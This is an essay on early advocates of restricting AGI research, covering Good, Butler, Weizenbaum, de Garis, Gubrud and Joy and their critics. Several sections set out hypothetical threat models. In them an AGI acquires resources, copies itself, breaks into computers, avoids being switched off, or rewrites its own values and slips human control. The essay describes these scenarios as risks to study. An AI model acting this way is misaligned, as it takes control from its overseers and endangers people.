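# Dissenters who advocated restricting AGI research before 2015

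## AGI, the people who worried about it, and what restricting it meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Narrow AI handles a single domain, such as chess or arithmetic. The physicist Mark Gubrud coined the term AGI in 1997, when no system came close to fitting it. By then several scientists had suggested that such machines could end humanity, and over the next two decades a small group of researchers studied that possibility. Before 2015 few of them asked the world not to build AGI, because most wanted to make it safe and some hoped to build it themselves. The handful who wanted to stop or restrict the work disagreed about what to stop and how.

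### Why an indifferent machine could be dangerous

Much of the later debate starts from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than its human makers could, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Its product would now usually be called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field.

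Good had an economic reason for expecting an abrupt jump to ultraintelligence. He thought nobody would pay for a machine with ordinary human abilities, since people are cheaper to produce. But if engineers could build such a machine at all, he guessed, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

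Good was also in favour of building the machine. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book, points to two things that people who quote Good usually leave out. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. And his famous remark that it would be the last invention people need ever make was conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not followed his own thought to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

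Good eventually came to a similar view. In 1998, in a biographical note for a computing award, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, among papers Good's former assistant gave him, so it is very unlikely to have influenced anyone before then. Good compared humanity to lemmings. He did not conclude that people should refuse to build the machine, because he thought international competition made refusal impossible.

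An intelligence explosion would not in itself make a machine hostile, but the case for danger does not depend on hostility. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, sets out the reasoning that most worried researchers shared. Whatever goal a machine pursues, it will usually do better with more resources, and it will do better if nobody switches it off. A capable machine with no regard for people would therefore tend to acquire resources, copy itself and break into other computers, and it would spare people only as far as that served its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the subject, wrote that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

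Giving the machine some regard for people, the obvious remedy, is difficult because nobody has written down human values precisely enough to program. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as it can might alter people's brains so that they want only things that are easy to supply. If the designers got nearly everything right but forgot that people value novelty, the result could be Yudkowsky's example of a solar system full of minds that live through one excellent experience again and again. Even a machine that understood what its makers had meant would have no reason to act on it if its goals were different.

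Good's explosion is only one way AGI might gain great power. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a slower one, in which businesses and governments hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better and cost less, until nobody can take back control. They also describe a faster one that needs no self-improvement. Published estimates of the brain's computing capacity ranged from about 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and by November 2012 the fastest supercomputer managed about 10^16 (the units do not convert exactly). If the hardware already existed and only the software was missing, whoever developed the software could run thousands or millions of copies at once.

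Many well-informed people rejected all this. The computer scientist Gordon Bell and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought AGI remote. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about it an "imprudent pastime" that drew attention away from nearer threats. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, noted that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved without limit, which challenges the central premise of Good's argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that machines need not be much cleverer than people to be dangerous, if they can copy themselves and coordinate well. To the objection that AGI was remote, they answered that people generally accept that asteroid impacts deserve study, though even a high estimate puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening one in a given century below 0.1%.

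They argued more broadly that doing nothing makes sense only for someone confident that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that no useful work is yet possible, or that human extinction would not matter. This is a fair test, and it makes the failure to call for a halt more puzzling, because most of the people who made no such call had considered and rejected all four beliefs. They also knew that making some AGIs safe would not be enough, since one unsafe AGI in careless hands might do the damage. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this a "frequently forgotten point", and it seems to lead directly to the question of what other people should be allowed to build.

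### A small community with a constructive aim

Few people worried about AGI in this period. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which began in 2005. The forum LessWrong grew out of posts that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 for the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, supplied much of the early money. Here, "the risk community" means these groups and the people around them. They focused on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

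According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI and the Oxford institute did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014 and together spent only $1.75 million. Spending roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million. A community this small could have asked for limits on AGI research but could not have imposed them.

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the Singularity Institute's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. The oldest organisation in the field thus began by trying to set off Good's intelligence explosion in the right way. The institute changed the wording in 2007 and came to focus on reducing the danger, but it still preferred differential progress, which means speeding up safety work relative to work that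 makes AI more capable.

Members of the community knew about the alternatives. When Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, announced the first version of the survey, 82 pages long with over 250 references, he mentioned proposals for regulating AGI "or even banning it altogether". The published survey lists giving up AGI research among society's possible responses, but not among the most promising ones. For the medium term, those included regulation, merging people with machines, and confining AGI. For the long term, they included teaching machines human values or modelling them on humans. Sotala and his co-author included regulation even though they thought it unlikely to come soon, given that mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat.

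### Confine it, restrict it, or do not build it

Proposals for outside control of AGI range from mild to strict. The mildest is confinement, which lets researchers build the machine but keeps it cut off from the outside world so that it can do little harm. Restriction limits the research instead. It includes any outside limit, from review committees and funding limits up to a ban, and it may be permanent or a moratorium, which lasts for a time or until someone meets stated conditions. The strictest proposal is that nobody build AGI at all. A government might enforce that by law, or researchers might choose it themselves. That choice is usually called relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology as too dangerous.

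These positions rest on different guesses about where control is still possible. Confinement depends on people being able to contain a machine smarter than they are. Restriction depends on officials recognising dangerous research before it succeeds, and refusing to build AGI depends on everyone who could build it also refusing.

| Writer | Dates | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo de Garis, AI researcher | 1989–2005 | None of his own: foretold a war over whether to build superhuman machines, and leaned towards building them |
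| Mark Gubrud, physicist | 1997 | Restrict: arms control, to head off a military race |
| Bill Joy, computer scientist | 2000 | Do not build: relinquish the most dangerous lines of research |
| Bill McKibben, environmental writer | 2003 | Do not build: present technology is enough |
| Bill Hibbard, computer scientist | 2001–2005 | Restrict: regulate AGI so that it values people's long-term well-being |
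| Anthony Berglas, software engineer | by 2012 | Restrict: limit computer power |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2011–2014 | Confine and restrict: sealed-off AI, and review boards for research |
| James Barrat, documentary film-maker | 2013 | Chiefly a warning to general readers |

De Garis shows that fear of AGI is a poor guide to what a person wanted done about it. Few people described the conflict more darkly, yet Sotala and Yampolskiy cite him for the view that in cosmic terms, with hundreds of billions of stars in this galaxy alone, the loss of one planet's inhabitants might not matter if something more intelligent replaced them. Yampolskiy takes up two places on the scale because the review boards he proposed could do anything from supervising a project to forbidding it, and such boards are compatible with confining any AGI they allow.

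### Butler's war on the machines

Long before any of these writers, Samuel Butler had taken up the extreme end of the scale, at least on paper. Butler was an Englishman in his twenties who had been reading Darwin. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has arisen after the minerals, plants and animals. Butler argues that human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals, only faster, because people keep the useful ones, improve them, and give them more and more power to regulate themselves. He says people will eventually find that they have bred their own successors, and will stand to the machines as horses and dogs now stand to people.

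He then calls for "war to the death" against machines. He wants every one destroyed and the human race returned to its primeval condition.

Butler's letter gives good reasons to doubt that he meant his call for war on the machines. He counts anything descended from the lever as a machine, so his programme would do away with pulleys and screws. In a solemn footnote, he describes the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. He also looks forward to two steam engines producing offspring, though he concedes that this is some way off. Just before declaring war, he argues that domesticated humans would probably be better off than they are now, since the machines would need them as keepers and would treat them kindly. A writer who wanted to frighten readers into action would be unlikely to include that argument. When the newspaper reprinted the letter in 1935, its editors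 noted that he had developed the same ideas in "The Book of the Machines", chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Butler was joking, but he also had a serious argument. He foresees the reply that people cannot give up their machines, and answers that this only proves how far their servitude has gone. Good's image of lemmings, 135 years later, is a grimmer version of the same thought. Both treat a society's inability to stop as part of the danger. Butler also wrote that machines depend on people until they can reproduce without them, which is when humans would lose their bargaining power. The same statement about design instead of reproduction would fit in Good's paper.

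### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, whether or not computers can perform them. In the mid-1960s he had written Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning a person's statements back into questions. His secretary knew what the program was, but still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* describes how the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted computer therapy, and how the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined arrays of terminals, like telephone booths, offering it for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum later called computer therapy "an obscene idea".

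Buchanan (1976), a fellow computer scientist, reduces the book to a short argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Its premises are roughly that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into words. Its conclusion is that it is wrong to use computers for work that requires understanding and empathy.

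By the middle premise, Weizenbaum meant that however intelligent a computer becomes, its intelligence will be alien to some human affairs, because it learns without a childhood or a body like ours. McCarthy took the premise as a claim that machines will never be very clever. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied by quoting his own book, which said he could see no way to set a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain.

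Weizenbaum objected to a machine that does just what its owners want, whereas Good, in his later years, and Yudkowsky feared extinction by a machine that slips out of control. Eliza had no goals and ran on a few rules of thumb; the harm lay in what patients might come to think of themselves after confiding in it. A proof that AGI was safe would have answered the fear of extinction but not Weizenbaum's objection. Preventing extinction also requires somebody to stop every dangerous project everywhere, while Weizenbaum appealed to the conscience of each scientist. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, he thought that ethics came down to renunciation, and that scientists must "learn to say 'No!'"

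Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and in the same year he attacked research on recombinant DNA on similar grounds. AGI would plainly fall under that rule, but Buchanan objected that almost any research on energy, transport or communication that is interesting enough to matter in the next century also has side effects that nobody can foresee. This is a strong objection to the rule as a general principle, and anyone who wants to single out AI has to explain why it is worse than other research.

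John McCarthy, who helped to organise the 1956 workshop from which AI took its name and founded MIT's AI laboratory with Marvin Minsky, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" and its attitude "more-human-than-thou". Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". He added that if a task is wrong in itself, neither a human nor a computer should do it. Weizenbaum agreed but denied that this settled anything, since both men thought psychotherapy worth doing and disagreed about the word "cure". Lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, he replied, but one has to ask what harm it does. A patient treated by a machine may learn to see himself as an object, and Weizenbaum could not count that as a cure in any reasonable sense.

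McCarthy's test has the advantage that a clinical trial could apply it, while the harm to the human self-image that concerned Weizenbaum is hard to measure, and he offered no way to measure it. But a trial that counts only symptoms would miss that harm even if it were real, so McCarthy assumed part of what was in dispute by choosing this test.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum also fought over speech recognition research, which the Pentagon was then funding. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the military paid for the research in order to listen in on telephone calls. Weizenbaum answered that he had actually said the sponsor wanted an automated battlefield, and that large organisations such as governments would use the technology for snooping once they had it. His argument was about what others would later do with the results, whatever the researchers intended.

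Buchanan was more troubled by how Weizenbaum proposed to decide such cases. Weizenbaum had asked why a refusal to do dangerous research should need explaining at all. Buchanan thought this was itself a kind of madness. He wrote that if scientists give no reasons for halting a line of work, the public and its legislators cannot make an informed decision about it.

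## Warnings of war over superhuman machines, 1989–2008

Hugo de Garis spent two decades giving the public and legislators reasons both for stopping work on superhuman machines and for continuing it. He came from Sydney, had degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and at 40 left the computer industry to take a doctorate in AI in Brussels. In May 1989 he wrote an essay about machines vastly more intelligent than people, which he called "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". The *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it the following year.

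De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, compared the AI researchers of his day with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom thought hard about life with the bomb just after learning to split uranium. He saw one important difference: people control an atomic bomb because it is stupid, and they would not have that advantage with an artilect.

### Why friendly machines might not stay friendly

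De Garis accepted that engineers would build intelligent machines that remained obedient, but he worried about a machine clever enough to redesign itself. It would test changes to parts of itself and keep the ones that worked. Because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, it might soon be beyond human understanding.

A machine that alters itself at random needs a standard for judging which changes worked. It can judge changes to its lower-level parts by the standards set higher up, but nothing in the machine judges the top level, so changes there need another standard. De Garis could think of only one that nature had used, survival, and he thought artilects might have no alternative to it. Selection for survival gives no weight to human welfare. The "moral circuits" that the makers had installed might change until the machine felt no more for people than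 people feel for mosquitoes. If materials then ran short, it might decide to remove the inferior species that consumed the most. People could not detect the change by inspecting the machine, because understanding its implications would take a greater intellect than theirs. He therefore dismissed the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are meant to keep robots harmless and obedient, as useless for such a machine.

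The 1990 essay mostly assumes that the machine changes by chance. The argument is weaker for a machine that plans. If such a machine had some regard for people, it would foresee that losing this regard would lead to results it now considers bad, so it would have a reason not to change that part of itself.

In *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005, De Garis (2001) gives a reason for the assumption. The brain has about a quadrillion connections, and he doubted that anyone could specify so many by hand. The only practical method was the one he used in his own laboratory, which was to mutate a circuit, test it, keep the best versions and repeat. He called this evolutionary engineering and admitted that he usually did not try to understand the resulting circuits. Someone who cannot explain the machine they have built cannot predict how a smarter one will behave. Factory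 tests would not solve this problem, since a machine of human intelligence might do something dangerous during the test. This is a good case that nobody could be sure an artilect was friendly, but a weaker case that a friendly artilect would turn hostile.

### A ban, for the sake of argument

De Garis thought people would have to decide whether to allow artilects within 20 to 50 years, between 2009 and 2039. He doubted that any state would by then be strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on development beyond an agreed point. He expected armed forces to argue against stopping in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers, and thought the funding might continue until it was too late. He concluded that artilects alone were a very strong reason to establish a "skeleton world government" within a generation. He thought better telecommunications and the growth of a world language made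 this less naive than it sounded.

De Garis then invited his readers to imagine that a ban, or at least a moratorium, was in force, and asked whether it should last forever. He suggested that humanity might have a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing might be a crime on a cosmic scale. He called people who would take this view Cosmists and their opponents Terras, which he later changed to Terrans. He considered sending the Cosmists to build their machines on a distant planet, but the artilects might come back. In 1989 he wanted a world government that could enforce a ban, and a new branch of moral philosophy to work out whether it should, but he did not call for the ban itself.

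By 2001 he had worked out how a ban might come about and fail. It would follow an accident, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. The United Nations would then try to cap machine intelligence at a safe level. Countries that depended on the industry might refuse. In his example, Japan would lose its markets if it complied while Korea or China did not. In countries that did comply, committed researchers would work in secret or move abroad. If one person could build an artilect in a basement, even democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the cap.

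De Garis still expected further accidents to eventually win over nearly every government. The remaining Cosmists would then form a secret society. A few hundred of them, perhaps posing as asteroid miners, would set up a space colony where they could build artilects and develop a weapon to hold off the Earth. War would break out after the Terrans discovered them. He thought there might be several such wars before the Cosmists won.

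He expected military laboratories to be the last to stop, because governments would protect them even from a hostile majority and public opposition would mostly make them more secretive. He also noted that weapons researchers who became alarmed would resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists among those who stayed. The same problem weakens Weizenbaum's reliance on each scientist's conscience, since the most conscientious scientists would leave the field.

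### From household robots to a war that kills billions

In 2008 de Garis gave a shorter version of the forecast, this time with the war on Earth. *The Artilect War*, a conference paper with the same title as his book, starts with consumer products. Companies sell household robots that become smarter every year, and the industry grows into the largest in the world. Owners begin to ask how smart the robots will get and whether anyone can stop them. Political parties form around these questions. Besides Cosmists and Terrans, there are Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. De Garis thought the Cyborgs would only make things worse, because Terrans would regard them as artilects in human form.

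In de Garis's scenario, the argument turns violent as the gap between robots and people narrows. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs burn down robot factories. The Terrans realise that they must act while humans can still win. They stage a worldwide coup, take over the global government that de Garis thought likely to exist by mid-century, and start killing millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments closely and armed themselves, strike back, and billions of people die.

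In 1989 de Garis presented a world government as the remedy, but by 2008 he described it as the means by which one side tries to exterminate the other. He does not remark on the change, though it points to a difficulty with global enforcement. An authority strong enough to stop everyone from building artilects would also be well worth capturing.

The Terrans follow the usual logic of preventive war, planning to strike early because they expect to lose if they wait. The Cosmists know this and arm themselves, which confirms the Terrans' fears. This logic holds only if the two sides cannot compromise. De Garis insisted that the choice was binary, but the cap on machine intelligence in his 2001 draft is a compromise, and he rejected it mainly because he thought nobody could police it. He is inconsistent on this point, writing in one passage that a lone researcher might build an artilect in a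 basement and a few pages later that isolated individuals are unlikely to have the equipment. If artilects needed a large organisation and special plant, inspectors would have something to look for, and war would be much less certain.

### Two extrapolations

De Garis supported the forecast with two calculations, one about machines and one about wars.

De Garis put the human brain at about 10^16 bit operations a second, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and a maximum of about 10 bits a second per connection. For the artilect, he extended Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until engineers could store one bit on a single atom, which he expected by about 2020. A hand-held object contains roughly 10^24 atoms. If each one switches in a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds, the object performs about 10^39 operations a second.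 The 2008 paper gives roughly 10^40, which is 10^24, or a trillion trillion, times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would perform 10^52 operations a second.

De Garis's multiplication is correct, but Moore's Law does not supply all the numbers in it. The law describes flat chips, and a square centimetre of surface with one bit on every atom would hold something like 10^15 bits, a billion times fewer than he needed. He therefore had to assume a solid object filled with working atoms. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature 10^40 erasures a second would release about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the whole Earth. De Garis wrote that ordinary circuits at this scale would explode. He assumed reversible computing instead, which in principle avoids the heat because it never erases information, but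 extrapolating chip sizes could not show that such a machine was possible.

He wrote that the top supercomputers of 2008 performed close to 10^16 operations a second. Getting from there to 10^40 would take 80 doublings, or 80 to 160 years at one doubling every one or two years. The faster rate, sustained throughout, would produce the machine by about the end of the century, when he expected the war.

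A more basic objection is that speed is not intelligence. De Garis conceded that those supercomputers were "far from being intelligent by human standards", even though they nearly matched his estimate for the brain. He thought the missing element was knowledge of how the brain's circuits perform intelligent tasks, and he expected nanotechnology to give neuroscientists the tools to find out. Some of his colleagues had accused him of treating memory and speed as sufficient for intelligence. He replied in 2001 that nature already assembles molecules into intelligent beings, so science could in time copy the method. That is a good reason to think a machine of human intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show that a machine with a trillion trillion times the speed would have a trillion trillion times the "mental capacities". The 2008 paper nevertheless says that it "proves" this. De Garis hardly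 needed the figure if, as Sotala and Yampolskiy argued, a much smaller lead would be dangerous enough.

De Garis's second calculation used deaths in major wars. He drew a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), and extended it to a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions. He called this "gigadeath".

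Between 1815 and 1945 the death toll of major wars rose 50- to 100-fold, doubling every 20 to 23 years. At that rate, a major war in 2095 would kill between 4.5 and 20 billion people. The upper figure is more than twice the number of people now alive, so the trend has to break at some point. The trend is also based on only three wars. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed about 20 million people by common estimates, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War, and including it means the rise is no longer smooth. The same trend would give a great war in 2008 a toll of roughly 330 to 930 million, but by then the world had gone 63 years without a war on the scale of the Second World War.

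De Garis could answer that the curve predicts how many people a major war would kill, not when one will happen, since he called gigadeath the characteristic toll of any major war late in the century. But then the curve has nothing to do with artilects, and only his scenario gives any reason to expect a war over them.

### What his audiences said

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe people out. The votes were usually about even, ranging from 60/40 in favor to 60/40 against. He had expected about 10% to vote for building. He took the close split as a sign that the conflict would be especially bitter.

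The votes are weak evidence for that. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about artilects and had just heard a speaker who found the prospect magnificent. De Garis gives no dates or numbers of voters, and a yes or no answer to a hypothetical question does not show how strongly anyone felt, let alone whether they would kill for their view. De Garis did not rely on the votes much. In the 2001 draft he expected most people to side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear would outweigh curiosity.

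### A Cosmist who raised the alarm

De Garis was a Cosmist. For about ten years he presented both cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to take a side when he would not. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he wrote in 2001, and he thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if people never built artilects. He imagined a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into many-celled creatures, leaving a world without plants, people or Beethoven. He argued that if this would have been a tragedy, so would refusing to build artilects, even though building them might lead to billions of deaths. The story omits what makes the human case hard, that people, unlike bacteria, care whether they have descendants. De Garis himself wrote that he feared for his grandchildren.

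He described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and the idea that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He considered giving up his work on artificial brains but decided not to, because he thought machines close to human intelligence were decades away and robots could meanwhile take over boring and dangerous work. He wanted the debate to start early, so that people would be ready to decide once machines threatened to overtake them, and could stop the Cosmists if most people wished to. In 2008 he appealed to philosophers to develop an "artilect ethics". That year he was starting the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, a four-year effort with a budget of 3 million RMB to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved neural network modules. In his paper he cites the project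 as an example of technologists creating the problem.

De Garis could consistently build crude artificial brains while calling for a later vote on advanced ones, but his own analysis suggests the vote would come too late. He predicted that artificial brains would become the world's largest industry, that millions of people would depend on it for a living, and that rival armies would depend on its products. Each year of work he considered harmless would therefore make it harder for the public to choose to stop.

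De Garis's ideas got plenty of publicity. Journalists called him a visionary, which he took to mean someone ahead of his time and therefore easy to ignore. A BBC programme cast him as the pessimist and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as the optimist. When *Wired* interviewed him in 1997, the programmer Hal Finney described the interview to the Extropians, a mailing list of enthusiasts for technologies that would transform human beings. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) compared de Garis's forecast with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected intelligent machines to move into space but thought they would leave the Earth in peace for a while. Finney noted that de Garis was working on a brain of a million neurons, and remarked that he seemed to have "a ways to go before his machines take over". By de Garis's own count, a human brain has a hundred thousand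 times as many neurons. Finney did not discuss whether anyone ought to stop the work.

### Gubrud and the arms race between states

In the same year, Mark Gubrud gave a warning about war that did not depend on anyone's opinion of artilects. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) asks what armed states would do with advanced AI and molecular machines. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared the work as a poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The New Atlantis, a journal he later wrote for, describes him as an experimental physicist by training.

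The term AGI first appeared in this paper. Gubrud used it for machines at least as fast and complex as the brain that could learn, reason about things in general, and replace people at almost every stage of industry or war. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. The term attracted little notice until Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and other AI researchers came up with it independently in the early 2000s. They used it to name a research goal, while Gubrud needed a name for something that could run a mine or a factory, fly an aircraft and plan a battle without people.

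He argued that people had always limited the scale of war. Even in the Cold War, weapons designers grew tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, and people resisted "being herded into senseless wars". Once computers replace human brains, he wrote, a government will be able to order a fully automated war machine into action "without delay or resistance". An automated production system can also produce more of itself, so arsenals could grow exponentially.

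Most of the paper is about a faster way to reach the same position. It relies on assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Gubrud supposed that an advanced system might copy itself in as little as 15 minutes, and that a country would fall behind by a factor of about two for each generation it lost. A country that started an hour after its rival would therefore be four generations behind and face 16 times its own forces. A complete build-up might take only a day. No government could safely let a rival begin first, even if neither wanted a war, a situation strategists call arms race instability.

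Gubrud also expected crisis instability, a situation in which whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Huge numbers of small weapons from both sides would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and the closer they came to each other, the less time a surprise attack would take. Nuclear weapons might no longer deter anyone, since governments could dig shelters for their whole populations, mass-produce interceptors, or send insect-sized devices to disable an enemy's missiles. Alternatively, frightened governments might build nuclear warheads by the million. Gubrud did not expect one country to win the race outright, because finishing a few years early would be very expensive and rivals would not be far behind.

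Much of the paper's urgency comes from assemblers, but he wrote that advanced AI might lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers turned out to be unworkable. He acknowledged that automated factories using ordinary methods would probably copy themselves much more slowly. Without assemblers, then, governments would still have a reason to race, but would not have to respond within hours.

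Gubrud called for arms control but did not propose a ban on AGI. He thought the most urgent new step was a global treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming weapons at space from the ground. He also wanted governments to complete nuclear disarmament, to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and of space before anyone could exploit them, and to let treaty partners monitor their territory for signs of a massive build-up. Ultimately, he saw no way to avoid war except an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime", under which nations would keep their own local laws. He knew that the politics were unfavourable, because only public fear of war creates a demand for arms control, and that fear is lowest in peacetime, when governments could achieve most.

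Gubrud replied to people who dismissed such controls as unverifiable that inspectors can check a promise not to produce weapons in large numbers. This is a fair answer for missiles and factories, but it does not help much with AI software, which a laboratory can develop without building anything an inspector would notice. Gubrud proposed no limits on AI research itself.

He later came closer to opposing the machines themselves. In *Why Transhumanism Won't Work*, Gubrud (2010) attacked the idea of uploading, or transferring a human mind to a computer. He argued that any plausible method would have to take the brain apart and so would kill the person, whatever the copy believed. He made the same objection to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond human limits, because it assumes that the essence of humanity could survive in machines after living humans were gone.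 In the discussion below the article, Gubrud wrote that he would be surprised if 30 years passed without a system that could do everything a human can, and that he did not want "out of control technology" to take over his children's world. In the article he tried to persuade people not to want machines as successors, but he did not say how anyone might prevent them.

### Civil war and arms race compared

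Both men expected military rivalry to drive the development of these machines. De Garis forecast that rivalry between the United States and China would keep research going until the public turned on the builders, and that war would then break out over whether to build the machines. The war Gubrud warned of could happen without that disagreement, even if the machines obeyed every order. A reliable method of making AI friendly would remove the Terrans' main reason to fight, but it would not slow the arms race Gubrud described and might even speed it up, since generals would trust the machines sooner.

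The two forecasts also have different implications for restriction. In de Garis's 2001 version, the ban is meant to save humanity from machines, but it drives the Cosmists into hiding and gives them a reason to arm, leading to a war that kills much of humanity. If he was right, a ban is dangerous even when most people support it. Gubrud's argument supports limits if governments agree on them early, because smaller arsenals and regular inspections reduce the advantage of striking first.

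Gubrud's account is easier to believe, because states have often raced to build weapons out of fear of their rivals, and no population has yet gone to war over whether to build a machine. But his remedy requires governments to give up some sovereignty while they still feel safe, and de Garis had good reason to doubt that defence ministries would take that risk. De Garis in 1989 and Gubrud in 1997 both concluded that the world needed some form of common authority, but neither explained convincingly how to create it. Gubrud did at least name a first step, the treaty on space weapons, which governments could have signed without taking a position on AGI.

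## Joy, McKibben and the call to give up dangerous research, 2000–2006

Three years after Gubrud called for governments to control arsenals of self-copying machines, Bill Joy asked scientists not to invent such machines at all. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped develop the Java programming language, and had co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in April 2000 in *Wired*, a magazine that had enthusiastically promoted digital technology for most of a decade. The reporter John Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" who was departing from his industry's habitual optimism.

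### Three technologies that copy themselves

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. An engineered plague or a microscopic machine that builds more of its kind might keep spreading after its maker had lost control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Hughes (2007) makes a similar comparison in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, noting that guns don't produce more guns.

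Joy also thought that these technologies would be cheap. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and an industry that only a government can afford. Weapons based on the new technologies would need neither, so anyone with the right knowledge could make them. Joy foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

A simple calculation, not Joy's own, shows why the number of people able to destroy the world matters so much. If ten governments can do it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it in a given year, the total risk is about 1% a year. If a thousand laboratories can do it, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the total risk is about 63% a year.

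Robots do not fit this argument very well. Joy was more afraid that robots would displace people without anyone intending it than that a fanatic would build an intelligent one. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for machines of human intelligence. From there, he wrote, it was "only a small step to a robot species". He repeated Moravec's comparison that robots would affect humans as North American mammals had affected the marsupials of South America, which mostly died out after the continents joined. Joy's fear about AI was close to the one Good and de Garis had already described. The low cost of the technology mattered mainly because it increased the number of people who might take the first step.

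Several critics thought that step far larger than Joy did. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who wrote that chips and machines will not get smarter just because they get faster, let alone start to copy themselves. John Seely Brown, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and his colleague Paul Duguid argued at greater length in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that worries about robotics were premature. They thought artificial life would remain more a metaphor than a threat until it could take a class or get through a committee meeting. They pointed out that software agents were good at gathering and sorting data, which people do badly, but poor at anything that took judgement. They also said that robots could not learn in any significant way and so had no common sense.

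In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid added a poll from a 2000 robotics conference at MIT. The organisers had asked experts to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and their collective answer was zero.

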